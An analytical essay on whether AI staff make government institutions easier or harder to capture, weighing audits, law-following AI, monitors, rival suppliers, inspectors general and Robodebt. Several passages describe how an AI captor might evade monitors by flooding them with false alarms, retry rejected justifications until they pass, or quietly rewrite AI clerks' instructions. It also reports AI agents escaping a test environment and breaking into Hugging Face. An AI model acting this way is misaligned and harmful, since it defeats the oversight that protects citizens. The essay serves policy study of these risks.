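One objection is that losing one check does not make capture likely while so many others remain. Even if an office had no human staff, a losing bidder could sue, a journalist could trace who owned the winning company, and the ministry's drivers would know if nobody had fixed the brakes. Legislators could hold hearings, and voters could remove the government. Some of these outsiders would also have their own AI. Forethought agrees that seizing power would still be hard if everyone had access to similar capabilities, which is partly why it wants developers to share them with several independent parties.

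The reply is that outside checks often get their information from insiders. The scandals that Lawfare lists led to reforms only after an insider talked. Rozenshtein points out that to oversee the executive on national security, Congress depends on intelligence that the executive controls. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that legislatures often lack access and capacity. AI companies are not well placed to fill the gap, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Whistleblower advocates cited in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) say that insiders speed up detection and correction far more than outside monitoring does. Their comparison deserves some caution because they are advocates, but it fits the vehicle contract, where the losing bidder knows its own price and score but not that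 two of the other bids contained the same spelling mistake.

If outsiders rely on the same insiders, automating the insiders' jobs weakens several checks at once. A court needs someone to bring it evidence, a journalist needs a tip, and voters mostly learn what the court and the journalist have found. Counting these as separate protections therefore makes the institution look safer than it is. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, culture and the state would reliably correct each other, since they can also influence each other for the worse. The tobacco industry, for example, spent money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes. In the United States, some official checks have already weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Lawfare mentions mass firings of inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the growing difficulty of getting a court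 to block a policy while a case is under way.

The reply works better for covert capture than for open abuse. If a president used AI agents to arrest opponents, nobody would need a leak to find out. The reply is also weaker where the institution's decisions hurt someone who can tell what went wrong, such as a driver with faulty brakes. It is strongest for losses spread thinly over many people, such as a third added to the price of a maintenance contract, which no taxpayer would notice. Outsiders would need another source of information about those losses, and the AI staff might provide one. Forethought's policy paper acknowledges that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically leave records that other AI systems can examine.

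## The view that automated institutions would be harder to capture

One opposing argument is that AI staff may be harder for a captor to get past than people if software records what it did and why, and other software reads all of those records. This argument comes mostly from legal scholars who want to make government easier to oversee and who treat capture as one of several dangers. Much of it concerns AI systems that governments could require, which may not be the ones they buy.

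### Where AI staff might do better than people

Human auditors usually have time to check only a sample of files. Suppose the procurement office closes 2,000 contract files a year, the captor has steered six of them, and the auditors sample 5%. The chance that the sample includes at least one steered file is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The chance that it includes at least two, which the auditors would need to see the same suspicious supplier twice, is only about 3%. Software could read all 2,000 files and compare every pair of bids for shared spelling mistakes, though it might still miss the capture.

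The law professor Nicholas Caputo makes a similar point about government in general in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Starting another copy of an AI auditor is cheap, so it could check every decision that an AI clerk makes. Most official decisions now get no outside review, and many would probably remain unreviewed without an AI auditor.

AI staff also lack many of the interests that a captor can use to influence people. Officials care about their careers, friends and political causes, and many prefer easy work to hard work. A captor can bribe a purchasing officer, threaten a clerk's family, or hint to a compliance officer that they won't be promoted if they ask awkward questions. An AI clerk has no bank account, family or career, which is part of the appeal of Albania's AI minister. It also checks the last invoice of the week as carefully as the first.

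The same immunity makes an AI clerk harder to discipline. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that bureaucracies can discipline officials because people value promotion and fear jail, and an AI clerk does neither. Anyone trying to capture the institution also has no need to bribe the clerk if they can rewrite its instructions.

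The argument from records is stronger. When a human buyer gives a bid full marks, the reasons on the score sheet may not be the real ones, and the buyer may not know what those are. Caputo cites psychological research from the 1970s which found that people often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgments. An AI buyer's written reasons can be wrong too, but an auditor can test them by giving the same model the same bid with only the supplier's name changed and checking whether the score changes. Nobody can run that test on a person, who would remember the first bid. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of what influenced its score, though Caputo says current techniques give limited insight into large models.

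Forethought concedes that AI is in principle easier to audit, which carries some weight because the organisation worries mainly about AI-enabled coups. But it also warns that AI may work too fast for ordinary human oversight. In practice, then, other AI systems would do much of the auditing.

### Caputo and Broughel on scrutiny

Caputo argues more broadly that governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but that courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow what the experts are doing. Since the late nineteenth century, American law has mostly dealt with this by requiring agencies to follow more procedures. An outsider who cannot tell whether a decision was right can at least check that the agency gave reasons and answered objections. These procedures have accumulated. A recent change to one number in an air quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments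 and needed a 200-page explanation.

AI might make institutions harder to capture by making government easier to understand. Caputo uses the term "scrutability" for how easily outsiders can work out why an agency made a decision and who was responsible. A legislator's assistant could ask an AI system which assumptions drive a cost estimate, instead of reading thousands of pages. A losing bidder for a ministry contract might ask why the ministry required a workshop within ten kilometres of every depot.

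Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important AI system, so that the government's own AI stays open to scrutiny. The dossier would record the system's purpose, data, test results and changes, and name the officials who can authorise those changes. Agencies would have to give public notice of any update that significantly altered the system's decisions. Courts would practise "deference to audit", presuming that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had audited its AI to a set standard and obtained independent verification.

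The log of changes would probably be a captor's biggest obstacle. If it covered instructions as well as retraining, it would record who told the AI clerks to trust a signed job sheet over the vehicle list. The requirement for public notice would be easier to avoid. Six steered files out of 2,000 would shift the office's overall results by at most 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be below whatever threshold the law set. Judicial deference to audits could even help a captor who controlled the audit, because judges would then presume that the steered contracts were sound. But Caputo would spread the auditing among the agency's own auditors, GAO, inspectors general and perhaps a central review office, and would still let challengers win by proving a specific flaw.

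The economist James Broughel doubts that any of this would change how agencies behave. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) replies to a magazine essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel thinks Caputo explains what AI would let agencies do but leaves out what officials want. In his view, the public process is largely a formality and officials mostly make their decisions elsewhere, so Caputo is wrong to assume that "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used". He argues that an agency with more capacity and the same incentives would produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

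His main example is public comment on proposed regulations. A detailed comment used to take a lot of effort to write, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew something useful. AI makes such comments easy for anyone to produce. Even before that, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 change to US internet rules were fabricated. Agencies that cannot tell informed comments from fake ones may discount them all, which leaves informed people little reason to write.

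The same thing could happen inside the procurement office. The captor had to justify its claim of extreme urgency in writing, and a clumsy justification would have given the compliance officer grounds to refuse. An AI captor could write a polished one, with references to past breakdowns and a table of costs, which would make the file easier to understand than before but misleading.

In a note that accompanies Broughel's reply, Caputo calls the danger "scrutability theater" and agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could improve officials' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies directly. This answers Broughel only if outsiders can get the underlying records, not just the agency's explanation of them. For the vehicle contract, they would need the original bids, the instructions to the AI staff and some way to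 find out who owns the bidders. Even a very capable AI could not learn from the ministry's own summary that two of the losing companies belonged to the captor.

Caputo also says that his plan works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems that need it, and that if the two grow together, the dossier only adds paperwork.

### AI staff that refuse unlawful orders

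Audits mostly find problems after they happen. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, proposes AI agents that would prevent some of them by refusing to break the law. The agents would be loyal to whoever they worked for, but only within the law. Developers would train them to obey the law in general, relying on their ability to read statutes and court decisions, instead of programming in a list of rules. The paper gives priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic rules about injuring others, and leaves open how much further the proposal should go. AI agents would have legal duties without being legal persons, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes as the proposal's central innovation.

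The alternative to a law-following agent is an AI henchman, which O'Keefe and his co-authors compare to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. A law-following agent would behave more like someone who thinks the law is binding. The two might act identically under close supervision but would differ when lawbreaking was unlikely to be discovered, which is the situation a covert captor tries to create.

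Under one proposal, governments would test AI agents before using them in sensitive posts and reject any that score too low. Its proponents think lawsuits after the fact would be too weak. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same thing in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

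This would stop a captor only if the training works, and O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that current methods provide no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will behave as its developers intend. The test also has to predict what the agent will do in the job. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that test questions can leak into training data and that developers may find ways to game a test. After the test, somebody has to keep the captor from retraining or replacing the agent.

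The agent must also recognise that an action is illegal before it will refuse, so a captor could give it false facts without changing its principles. An honest AI clerk would pay for repairs to four cars the ministry no longer owned if someone had put them back on the vehicle list. Other steps might be legal, such as a demand for workshops near every depot, which is suspicious mainly because of who benefits.

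A captor could also target whoever decides what the law means for AI agents. *Law-Following AI* considers having agents predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether an agent could reject one. If the ministry's AI staff had to accept its legal department's opinions, a captor could concentrate on that department. A judge whose ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent at once would be an even better target. *Law-Following AI* suggests that randomly chosen panels of judges could settle disputes over interpretation.

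An agent that refuses too readily causes a different problem. At a workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, participants noted that automatic compliance could mean enforcing rules that officials had rarely applied, and that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. If AI clerks returned every invoice with a trivial defect, managers would soon want to make exceptions to the rules, and a captor could add its own exception to the ones they made.

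Law-following AI seems better suited to stopping a minister who gives plainly illegal orders than to stopping an AI captor that works by deception. It would be weakest against another copy of the same model, because the developers would have failed to control the model's aims, which would cast doubt on whether they had trained it to obey the law. A captor from a different developer would not raise that doubt.

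### Reports, official logs and rival suppliers

An AI clerk that refuses to pay an invoice protects the ministry once, but to expose the capture it must also tell somebody. A Lawfare article by legal scholars raises, as research questions, whether government AI could automatically report wrongdoing to Congress, send committees real-time updates, or comply with subpoenas without waiting for an official's approval. Forethought recommends automatic alerts about suspicious AI behaviour, which could go to congressional committees or to a body like the secret US court that approves intelligence surveillance.

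A monitor's reports help only if the captor cannot block or edit them and whoever receives them has the time and authority to act. Suppose an agency handles about 2,000 files a year, and a monitor catches all six that the captor steered but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The inspector receives about 106 reports, of which 100 are false alarms, and a small team could investigate that many. With 200,000 files and the same six steered, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and the inspector would probably ask an AI system to sort the reports. The captor would then have an incentive to influence that system or to generate more false alarms. Lawfare's scholars also doubt that inspectors general can remain independent of a president with growing power over the executive branch.

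Forethought also wants governments to log their use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as official records, which would make them harder to delete legally. Schmitz and Bryson caution that digital systems do not automatically keep the necessary records or protect them from alteration. Governments have to ask for both when they buy the system. An outside body should hold a copy of the logs, especially where the contract forbids the AI company from keeping any data, because the ministry might otherwise have the only copy.

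The log also has to include the details an investigator would need. For the four missing cars, it might read, "Vehicle list may be out of date. Signed job sheet attached. Payment approved." All of that could be true, but an investigator would learn much more from seeing the clerk's instruction to accept job sheets, which account added it, and when.

A ministry could also buy its AI clerks, compliance officers and auditors from different companies. Schmitz and Bryson give two reasons for such an arrangement, though they do not propose it. Identical systems could remove the variety of moral outlooks that leads some officials to question instructions or blow the whistle. Dependence on one provider would leave a government exposed if the provider lost interest, went bankrupt or made threats.

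The benefit depends on how independently the models fail. Suppose each of three models misses 30% of steered files. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same file only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of steered files contain something that fools all three, such as a false entry in the vehicle list, while each model's overall miss rate stays at 30%. The chance that all three miss a file rises to about 11%. So the ministry would need models that are trained separately, not just sold under different brand names, and that consult different records where possible and take instructions from different people. If one administrator could edit all three sets of instructions, the captor could compromise all three models with that administrator's password alone.

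### Why refusal and monitoring need each other

All these proposals rely on AI staff that are inclined to refuse a captor's orders, monitors the captor does not control, or both. Either safeguard alone leaves a large gap in protection against capture.

If AI staff refuse but nobody monitors the refusals, the captor can learn from them. For example, the captor submits a justification for skipping open competition, and the AI compliance officer rejects it and explains why. The captor then corrects the fault and tries again, and could make a hundred attempts in a morning. A human officer would probably become suspicious by the fifth attempt, but an AI officer that handled each submission separately might judge the hundredth as if it were the first.

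An AI that can report wrongdoing but cannot refuse to carry it out may catch it too late, as with any check that works after the fact. Somebody still has to recover the money and punish the company, and if the AI enforcement staff follow the captor's instructions, they will not act on the report.

The two would be much more effective together, because each refusal would alert someone outside the captor's reach. It is still unclear whether AI staff would refuse and report, and whether anyone can keep the monitors independent. The ministry would also have to set up these protections before a capture, because afterwards the captor would choose the suppliers. Before a capture, though, separate suppliers and outside copies of the logs might look like an unnecessary expense.

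## The view that human staff were never a strong defence

A third position is that the sceptics who trust an institution's staff to resist a captor and the scholars who fear losing that staff both overrate this obstacle. Most employees do what their institution asks, managers can move, dismiss or ignore the few who object, and captors have often controlled institutions staffed entirely by people. If that is right, automation changes less than either group thinks.

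### Why most officials go along

In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Ingber makes a careful version of this case about the US government. She describes one camp that fears a "deep state" of unelected officials who thwart the president, and another that hopes the same officials will restrain a president when Congress and the courts do not. Ingber belongs loosely to the hopeful camp but thinks both camps overestimate officials' freedom of action.

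The most obvious limits on an official's resistance come from managers, who can review the official's work, reassign it or take it over. Under President Reagan, for example, political appointees in the Justice Department's civil rights division reviewed almost everything that its career lawyers wrote. Objecting also takes work, because the official has to study the problem and write a persuasive memo, and may then not be invited to the next meeting. Colleagues also discourage dissent, because someone who keeps questioning an office's settled views makes work for everyone else and may look unprofessional.

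Organised resistance is therefore rare and usually mild. Ingber cites research finding that senior civil servants mostly follow the president's policy decisions. When 51 diplomats objected to President Obama's policy in Syria, they signed a memo arguing for a different one, and the public learned of the memo only through a leak.

Leaking is the main exception, since one person with the right document needs no allies. But a leak has little effect unless the public cares about it. If a clerk sent a reporter an invoice for repairs to four cars that the ministry no longer owned, the reporter might not think it was a story. Junior officials also risk harsher punishment than senior ones and often never see the most sensitive material. Most leaks come from the White House and other senior officials.

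Much of this evidence concerns policy disagreements, in which an official may comply because the president won an election. Rigging a tender is fraud, and Ingber notes that officials who suspect fraud have more options, such as going to an inspector general. More officials might object to fraud than to a policy they disagree with, but obedience experiments are a reason not to rely on this. In those experiments, many volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful shocks.

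Ingber also counts the ordinary slowness that hinders any change, good or bad, as resistance. This slowness would hamper a captor who needed new procedures, but once those were in place, it would also hamper a new minister who wanted to remove them.

### Captured institutions with a full staff

The history of state capture supports the third position. Post-Soviet businesspeople, drug cartels and family dynasties all worked through institutions staffed by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued welfare recipients for unlawful debts for years, even though no one had captured the institution running it.

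These cases prove that human staff are not a sufficient defence, but they cannot show how often staff succeed. A buyer who refuses to issue a rigged specification may end an attempted capture that is never recorded. Undiscovered captures are also missing from the record, so staff may succeed more or less often than the known cases suggest.

The human captors also had ways to influence staff that an AI might lack, such as party jobs, family ties and threats of violence. Money would be less of an obstacle, because an AI that had already steered a few contracts to its own companies could pay bribes from the profits.

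### The US inspectors general since January 2025

A clerk in a US agency who learned of a rigged tender could report it to the agency's inspector general. Congress set up the inspectors general's offices in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, and gave them the power to investigate without their agency's permission. On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired the inspectors general of 18 agencies, according to Lawfare. Later removals brought the total to nearly 20. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, objected that Congress had not received the 30 days' notice the law requires, according to PBS's *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies*. A federal court later ruled the mass firing unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under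 Trump*.

*From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an August 2026 investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, looks at what happened to the inspector general offices. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Employees told NOTUS that Mason stopped publishing early alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained. Mason also removed a report's sections on the loss of primary care doctors. Mason replied that the alerts were burdensome and achieved little, that the loss of doctors was outside the report's scope, and that the office has kept its independence. A White House spokesperson said that Trump was restoring integrity and transparency to the government.

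Employees in several inspector general offices told NOTUS that they were afraid. At the Education Department, managers moved a senior investigations official to technology services, so she lost her law enforcement status. A colleague said that agents now avoid doing anything that might attract attention. In the first half of the fiscal year, the offices in cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The average office has lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026).

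The fear may matter more than the departures. In the earlier example, the ministry had a dozen people who each had a 10% chance of defecting, so the chance that at least one would defect was 72%. If two of them leave, that falls to 65%. If all 12 stay but fear halves each person's chance of defecting, it falls to 46%.

Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an article in a newsletter about presidential power, agrees that the offices are weaker but describes several that still investigated senior officials. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for Homeland Security, told Congress that the department's secretary, Kristi Noem, and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. Cuffari had been investigating a $220 million advertising campaign, and Trump later fired Noem over it. An acting inspector general at the Pentagon completed a very critical report on the defence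 secretary. Both watchdogs may have had powerful support, since the White House may have wanted Noem gone and senators from both parties had asked for the Pentagon report. This fits Ingber's view that internal checks need help from outside.

The two accounts of the Labor Department are hard to reconcile. Executive Functions credits Trump's appointee, Anthony D'Esposito, with aggressively investigating the labor secretary. NOTUS reports that D'Esposito fired the official leading an inquiry into her almost immediately after he arrived. The secretary has since stepped down, but as of August the inspector general had not released a report.

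Newhouse (2026), in *Despite firings, acting IG says it's “the best time”*, reports that one acting inspector general said there had never been a better time to do such work, because of the focus on fraud. But according to *Trump fired the watchdogs. Their replacements have a different mission*, some of the new appointees have been looking for fraud in state programmes instead of in their own agencies. A captor would find such a watchdog more useful than a closed office, because it would still produce investigations and arrests.

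### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI later fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

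OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job.

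Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

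Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company also checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. OpenAI has published too little detail for anyone outside to settle the dispute.

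An earlier episode at the company is a clearer example of managers ignoring a warning. Months before the break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had the authority to fix the problem, but the tests went ahead. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times.

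### What a dismissal leaves behind

Both cases show that a leader can remove people who are in the way, even those whose job is to check the leader, but that this is hard to do quietly. Trump fired the inspectors general of 18 agencies in one night, but more than a year later most of the posts that require Senate approval were still vacant. A 2022 law largely restricts temporary replacements to senior staff who already work in an inspector general's office, and Executive Functions finds that the administration has mostly complied. As a result, most of the offices are not run by Trump's allies.

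The dismissals at OpenAI became news within days. The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, and three weeks later House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions. Dismissed staff still remember what they saw at work, and their dismissal gives journalists a reason to ask about it. Sometimes a dismissal backfires, as when Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017 and the deputy attorney general appointed a special counsel to continue the investigation that Trump wanted to end.

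Changing an AI employee can be much less conspicuous than dismissing a human one, because no colleague disappears and no former employee can talk to the press. Suppose the ministry's AI compliance officer keeps rejecting the claim that the vehicle contract is extremely urgent. An administrator could add a sentence to its instructions, or switch to a model that accepts the claim. If the ministry keeps a log, the change will be in it, but the entry will look much like any other software update.

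An AI employee can leave better evidence than a person in one respect, because an investigator can give the old and new versions the same file and compare their answers. This is possible only if the ministry has kept the old model and its instructions, and the investigator needs some reason to look for them.

Changes that need the AI developer's help are more likely to become public. A Lawfare article by legal scholars mentions attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. Outsiders know about these attempts partly because the companies employ people who can object. This protection also depends on staff, but at the AI company, and it does not cover a ministry that rewrites its own instructions.

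An AI captor would gain more from automating these jobs than a minister would. A minister can already dismiss a stubborn compliance officer and accept the bad publicity. An AI captor has no authority to dismiss anyone, so it would have to persuade a manager to do it or rely on managers ignoring complaints. If the staff were AI, it might need only the administrator's password to control them.

### If human staff were worth little

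How much protection the ministry loses through automation depends on how likely its staff were to expose the capture. The 10% chance for each person was only an illustration. If the true figure is 1%, the chance that at least one of a dozen staff would expose the capture is about 11%. Replacing them with AI that never objects would then reduce the ministry's protection by 11 percentage points instead of 72.

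That would make automation less alarming, but it would also weaken the sceptics' case. A captor would have almost a nine in ten chance of getting past a full human staff, so AI's need to work through people would offer little reassurance. The standard for AI staff would also be low, since a single AI clerk with a 20% chance of noticing and reporting the capture would protect the ministry better than the dozen people it replaced.

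## Why noticing and refusing are separate protections

Much of the disagreement so far comes from treating noticing and refusing as one protection. Caputo, who thinks AI could make government easier to oversee, mostly argues that software would read every file and notice more than people do. Forethought and the scholars in Lawfare mostly worry that AI staff would carry out orders that people would refuse. Both could be right about the same office, because an AI clerk might notice the four sold cars on the invoice and pay it anyway.

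To stop a captor, somebody has to notice the problem and also be in a position to refuse. Some posts allow both, and others allow only one or neither:

| | Can refuse | Cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Notices** | A compliance officer who reads the claim of extreme urgency and can withhold clearance | A compliance officer on Australia's Robodebt scheme who knows a debt is false, once software is raising the debts |
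| **Does not notice** | A budget holder who approves a contract from a one-page summary | A warehouse packer who sends boxes wherever the software directs |

Only the officer who can withhold clearance could stop a capture alone. The Robodebt officer and the budget holder each have only half of what they need to do that, so a captor would want to keep people like them from talking to each other.

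*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a paper about AI in government, retells a Chinese story in which a whole court could see the truth but hardly anyone could safely object. Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, presented a deer at court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted, and the rest were terrified of him from then on. In Niu's reading, Zhao Gao wanted to find out who would contradict him, not to fool anyone about the animal.

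### How Robodebt replaced officers' checks

Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, often based on an arithmetical shortcut. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recorded in unusual detail who saw the problem and what they did about it, although the scheme ran on ordinary software and was not a capture.

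The inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the procedure that Robodebt replaced. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply more precise pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

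Under Robodebt, the department wrote to tell recipients to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not disprove the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Wherever the result was too high for the benefit paid, the software raised a debt, usually with a 10% penalty.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other half. If the employer had given the whole year as the period of work, the software would spread the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat the person as having hidden A$500 a fortnight while unemployed. Australian law bases benefits on actual earnings each fortnight, so the resulting debt would be false. In 2014, DHS's analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the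 amount calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them all. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

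The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings but saved an estimated A$406 million, and it spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up. After several class actions, the cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people stand to receive tax-free compensation under a planned law, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

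### Who noticed

Officials saw the flaw before the scheme existed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law, advised in 2014 that averaging income might be inconsistent with the legislation. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists the warnings that followed. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at DSS, refused to support the proposal because the law assesses income by the fortnight. Two months later Andrew Whitecross, a more senior colleague, objected that it was inaccurate and probably unlawful, and that it defeated the purpose of paying people when they most needed money.

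Frontline staff noticed too. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that managers wanted staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", she wrote. A year later the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or recovered debts. Taylor replied that someone was misleading Campbell. According to The Canberra Times, senior officials met Taylor and said they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced nothing would change.

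The tax office, whose data the scheme depended on, was also uneasy. In July 2017 one of its senior directors asked DHS to stop using the data until it had explained how it was using them. The data matching continued. Earlier that year, in March, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS did not appeal. It generally corrected the individual cases it lost and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for DHS to continue.

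### Why noticing did not stop it

Before Robodebt, an officer who doubted a debt could stop it by not raising it. Robodebt's software raised debts without an officer, so an officer who knew that a debt was false could no longer stop it just by doing nothing. The debt went ahead unless somebody intervened, usually the recipient, who might need payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

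Automation was only partly to blame, though. Officers were still processing the averaged debts by hand when Taylor first complained, and the debts went out. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years the department still used averaging in between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations. The manual step did little good while the department's policy was to average, which supports the view that human staff were never a strong defence.

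The people with the authority to stop the scheme often did not hear the warnings. After DSS objected, a DHS manager removed "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft briefing for the minister. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging either, and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change, so Cabinet had little reason to use its power to refuse.

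In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with the false claim that DHS had since changed the process. The Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that conclusion against their critics for the next two years. In 2018 a law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

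The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the four other people it investigated, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. Wilson's case is a problem for any safeguard that relies on staff noticing things, because she had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015.

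Some people did have both the knowledge and the authority to act. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet because Morrison wanted to pursue it. Campbell called her failure to correct it an oversight. The public service commissioner later found that she had breached the service's rules 12 times, partly by responding inadequately to whistleblowers (The New Daily, 2024).

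The scheme ended after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The lawsuits led DHS to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaged income that November, five years after Mason's email.

Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would help people notice a similar scheme in the future. They include giving frontline staff better ways to give feedback, publishing the rules behind automated decisions, and setting up a body to monitor and audit those decisions. The recommendation for that body does not mention a power to halt a system.

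### The office of 40 in numbers

To see how much each protection contributes, suppose each of the procurement office's 40 staff has a 10% chance of noticing that someone is steering contracts, and anyone who notices has a 20% chance of refusing or reporting it. Each person then has a 2% chance of both noticing and acting, compared with the more generous 10% in the earlier example with a dozen staff. If they behave independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

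The chance that at least one of the 40 people notices is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. The office still fails nearly half the time because the people who notice do nothing.

Now suppose the ministry keeps four people and gives the other 36 posts to copies of one AI model, which all behave identically. The copies notice the steering 90% of the time. If r is the chance that they report what they have noticed, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − 0.98⁴ × (1 − 0.9r).

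| Staff | Chance that anyone notices | Chance that anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 99% | 55% |
| 4 people, and AI that never reports | 93% | 8% |
| 4 people, and AI that reports 5% of the time | 93% | 12% |
| 4 people, and AI that reports 90% of the time | 93% | 82% |

The chance of noticing has risen ninefold in each automated post, yet the office may be far easier to capture. To match the 40 people, the model would have to report what it notices about 57% of the time.

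The rates are invented. Surveys of workplace fraud and tests of AI models give a better idea of the real ones. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, that one refusal or report is enough to stop the captor, and that the 36 copies all make the same decision.

The assumption about the copies matters a lot if the model seldom reports. If each copy noticed and reported independently, a 5% reporting rate would give the office about an 82% chance of resisting instead of 12%, because 36 small chances add up. (The 82% matches the last figure in the table by coincidence.) Real copies would probably fall between these two cases.

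Robodebt is a good reason to doubt that one report is enough. Suppose every report goes to the same managers, and there is only a one in four chance that they will act, however many reports they get. The chance that reporting leads to action falls from 55% to 14% for the 40 people, and from 82% to 21% for the AI that usually reports. An honest model still does better than the people, but neither office is well protected.

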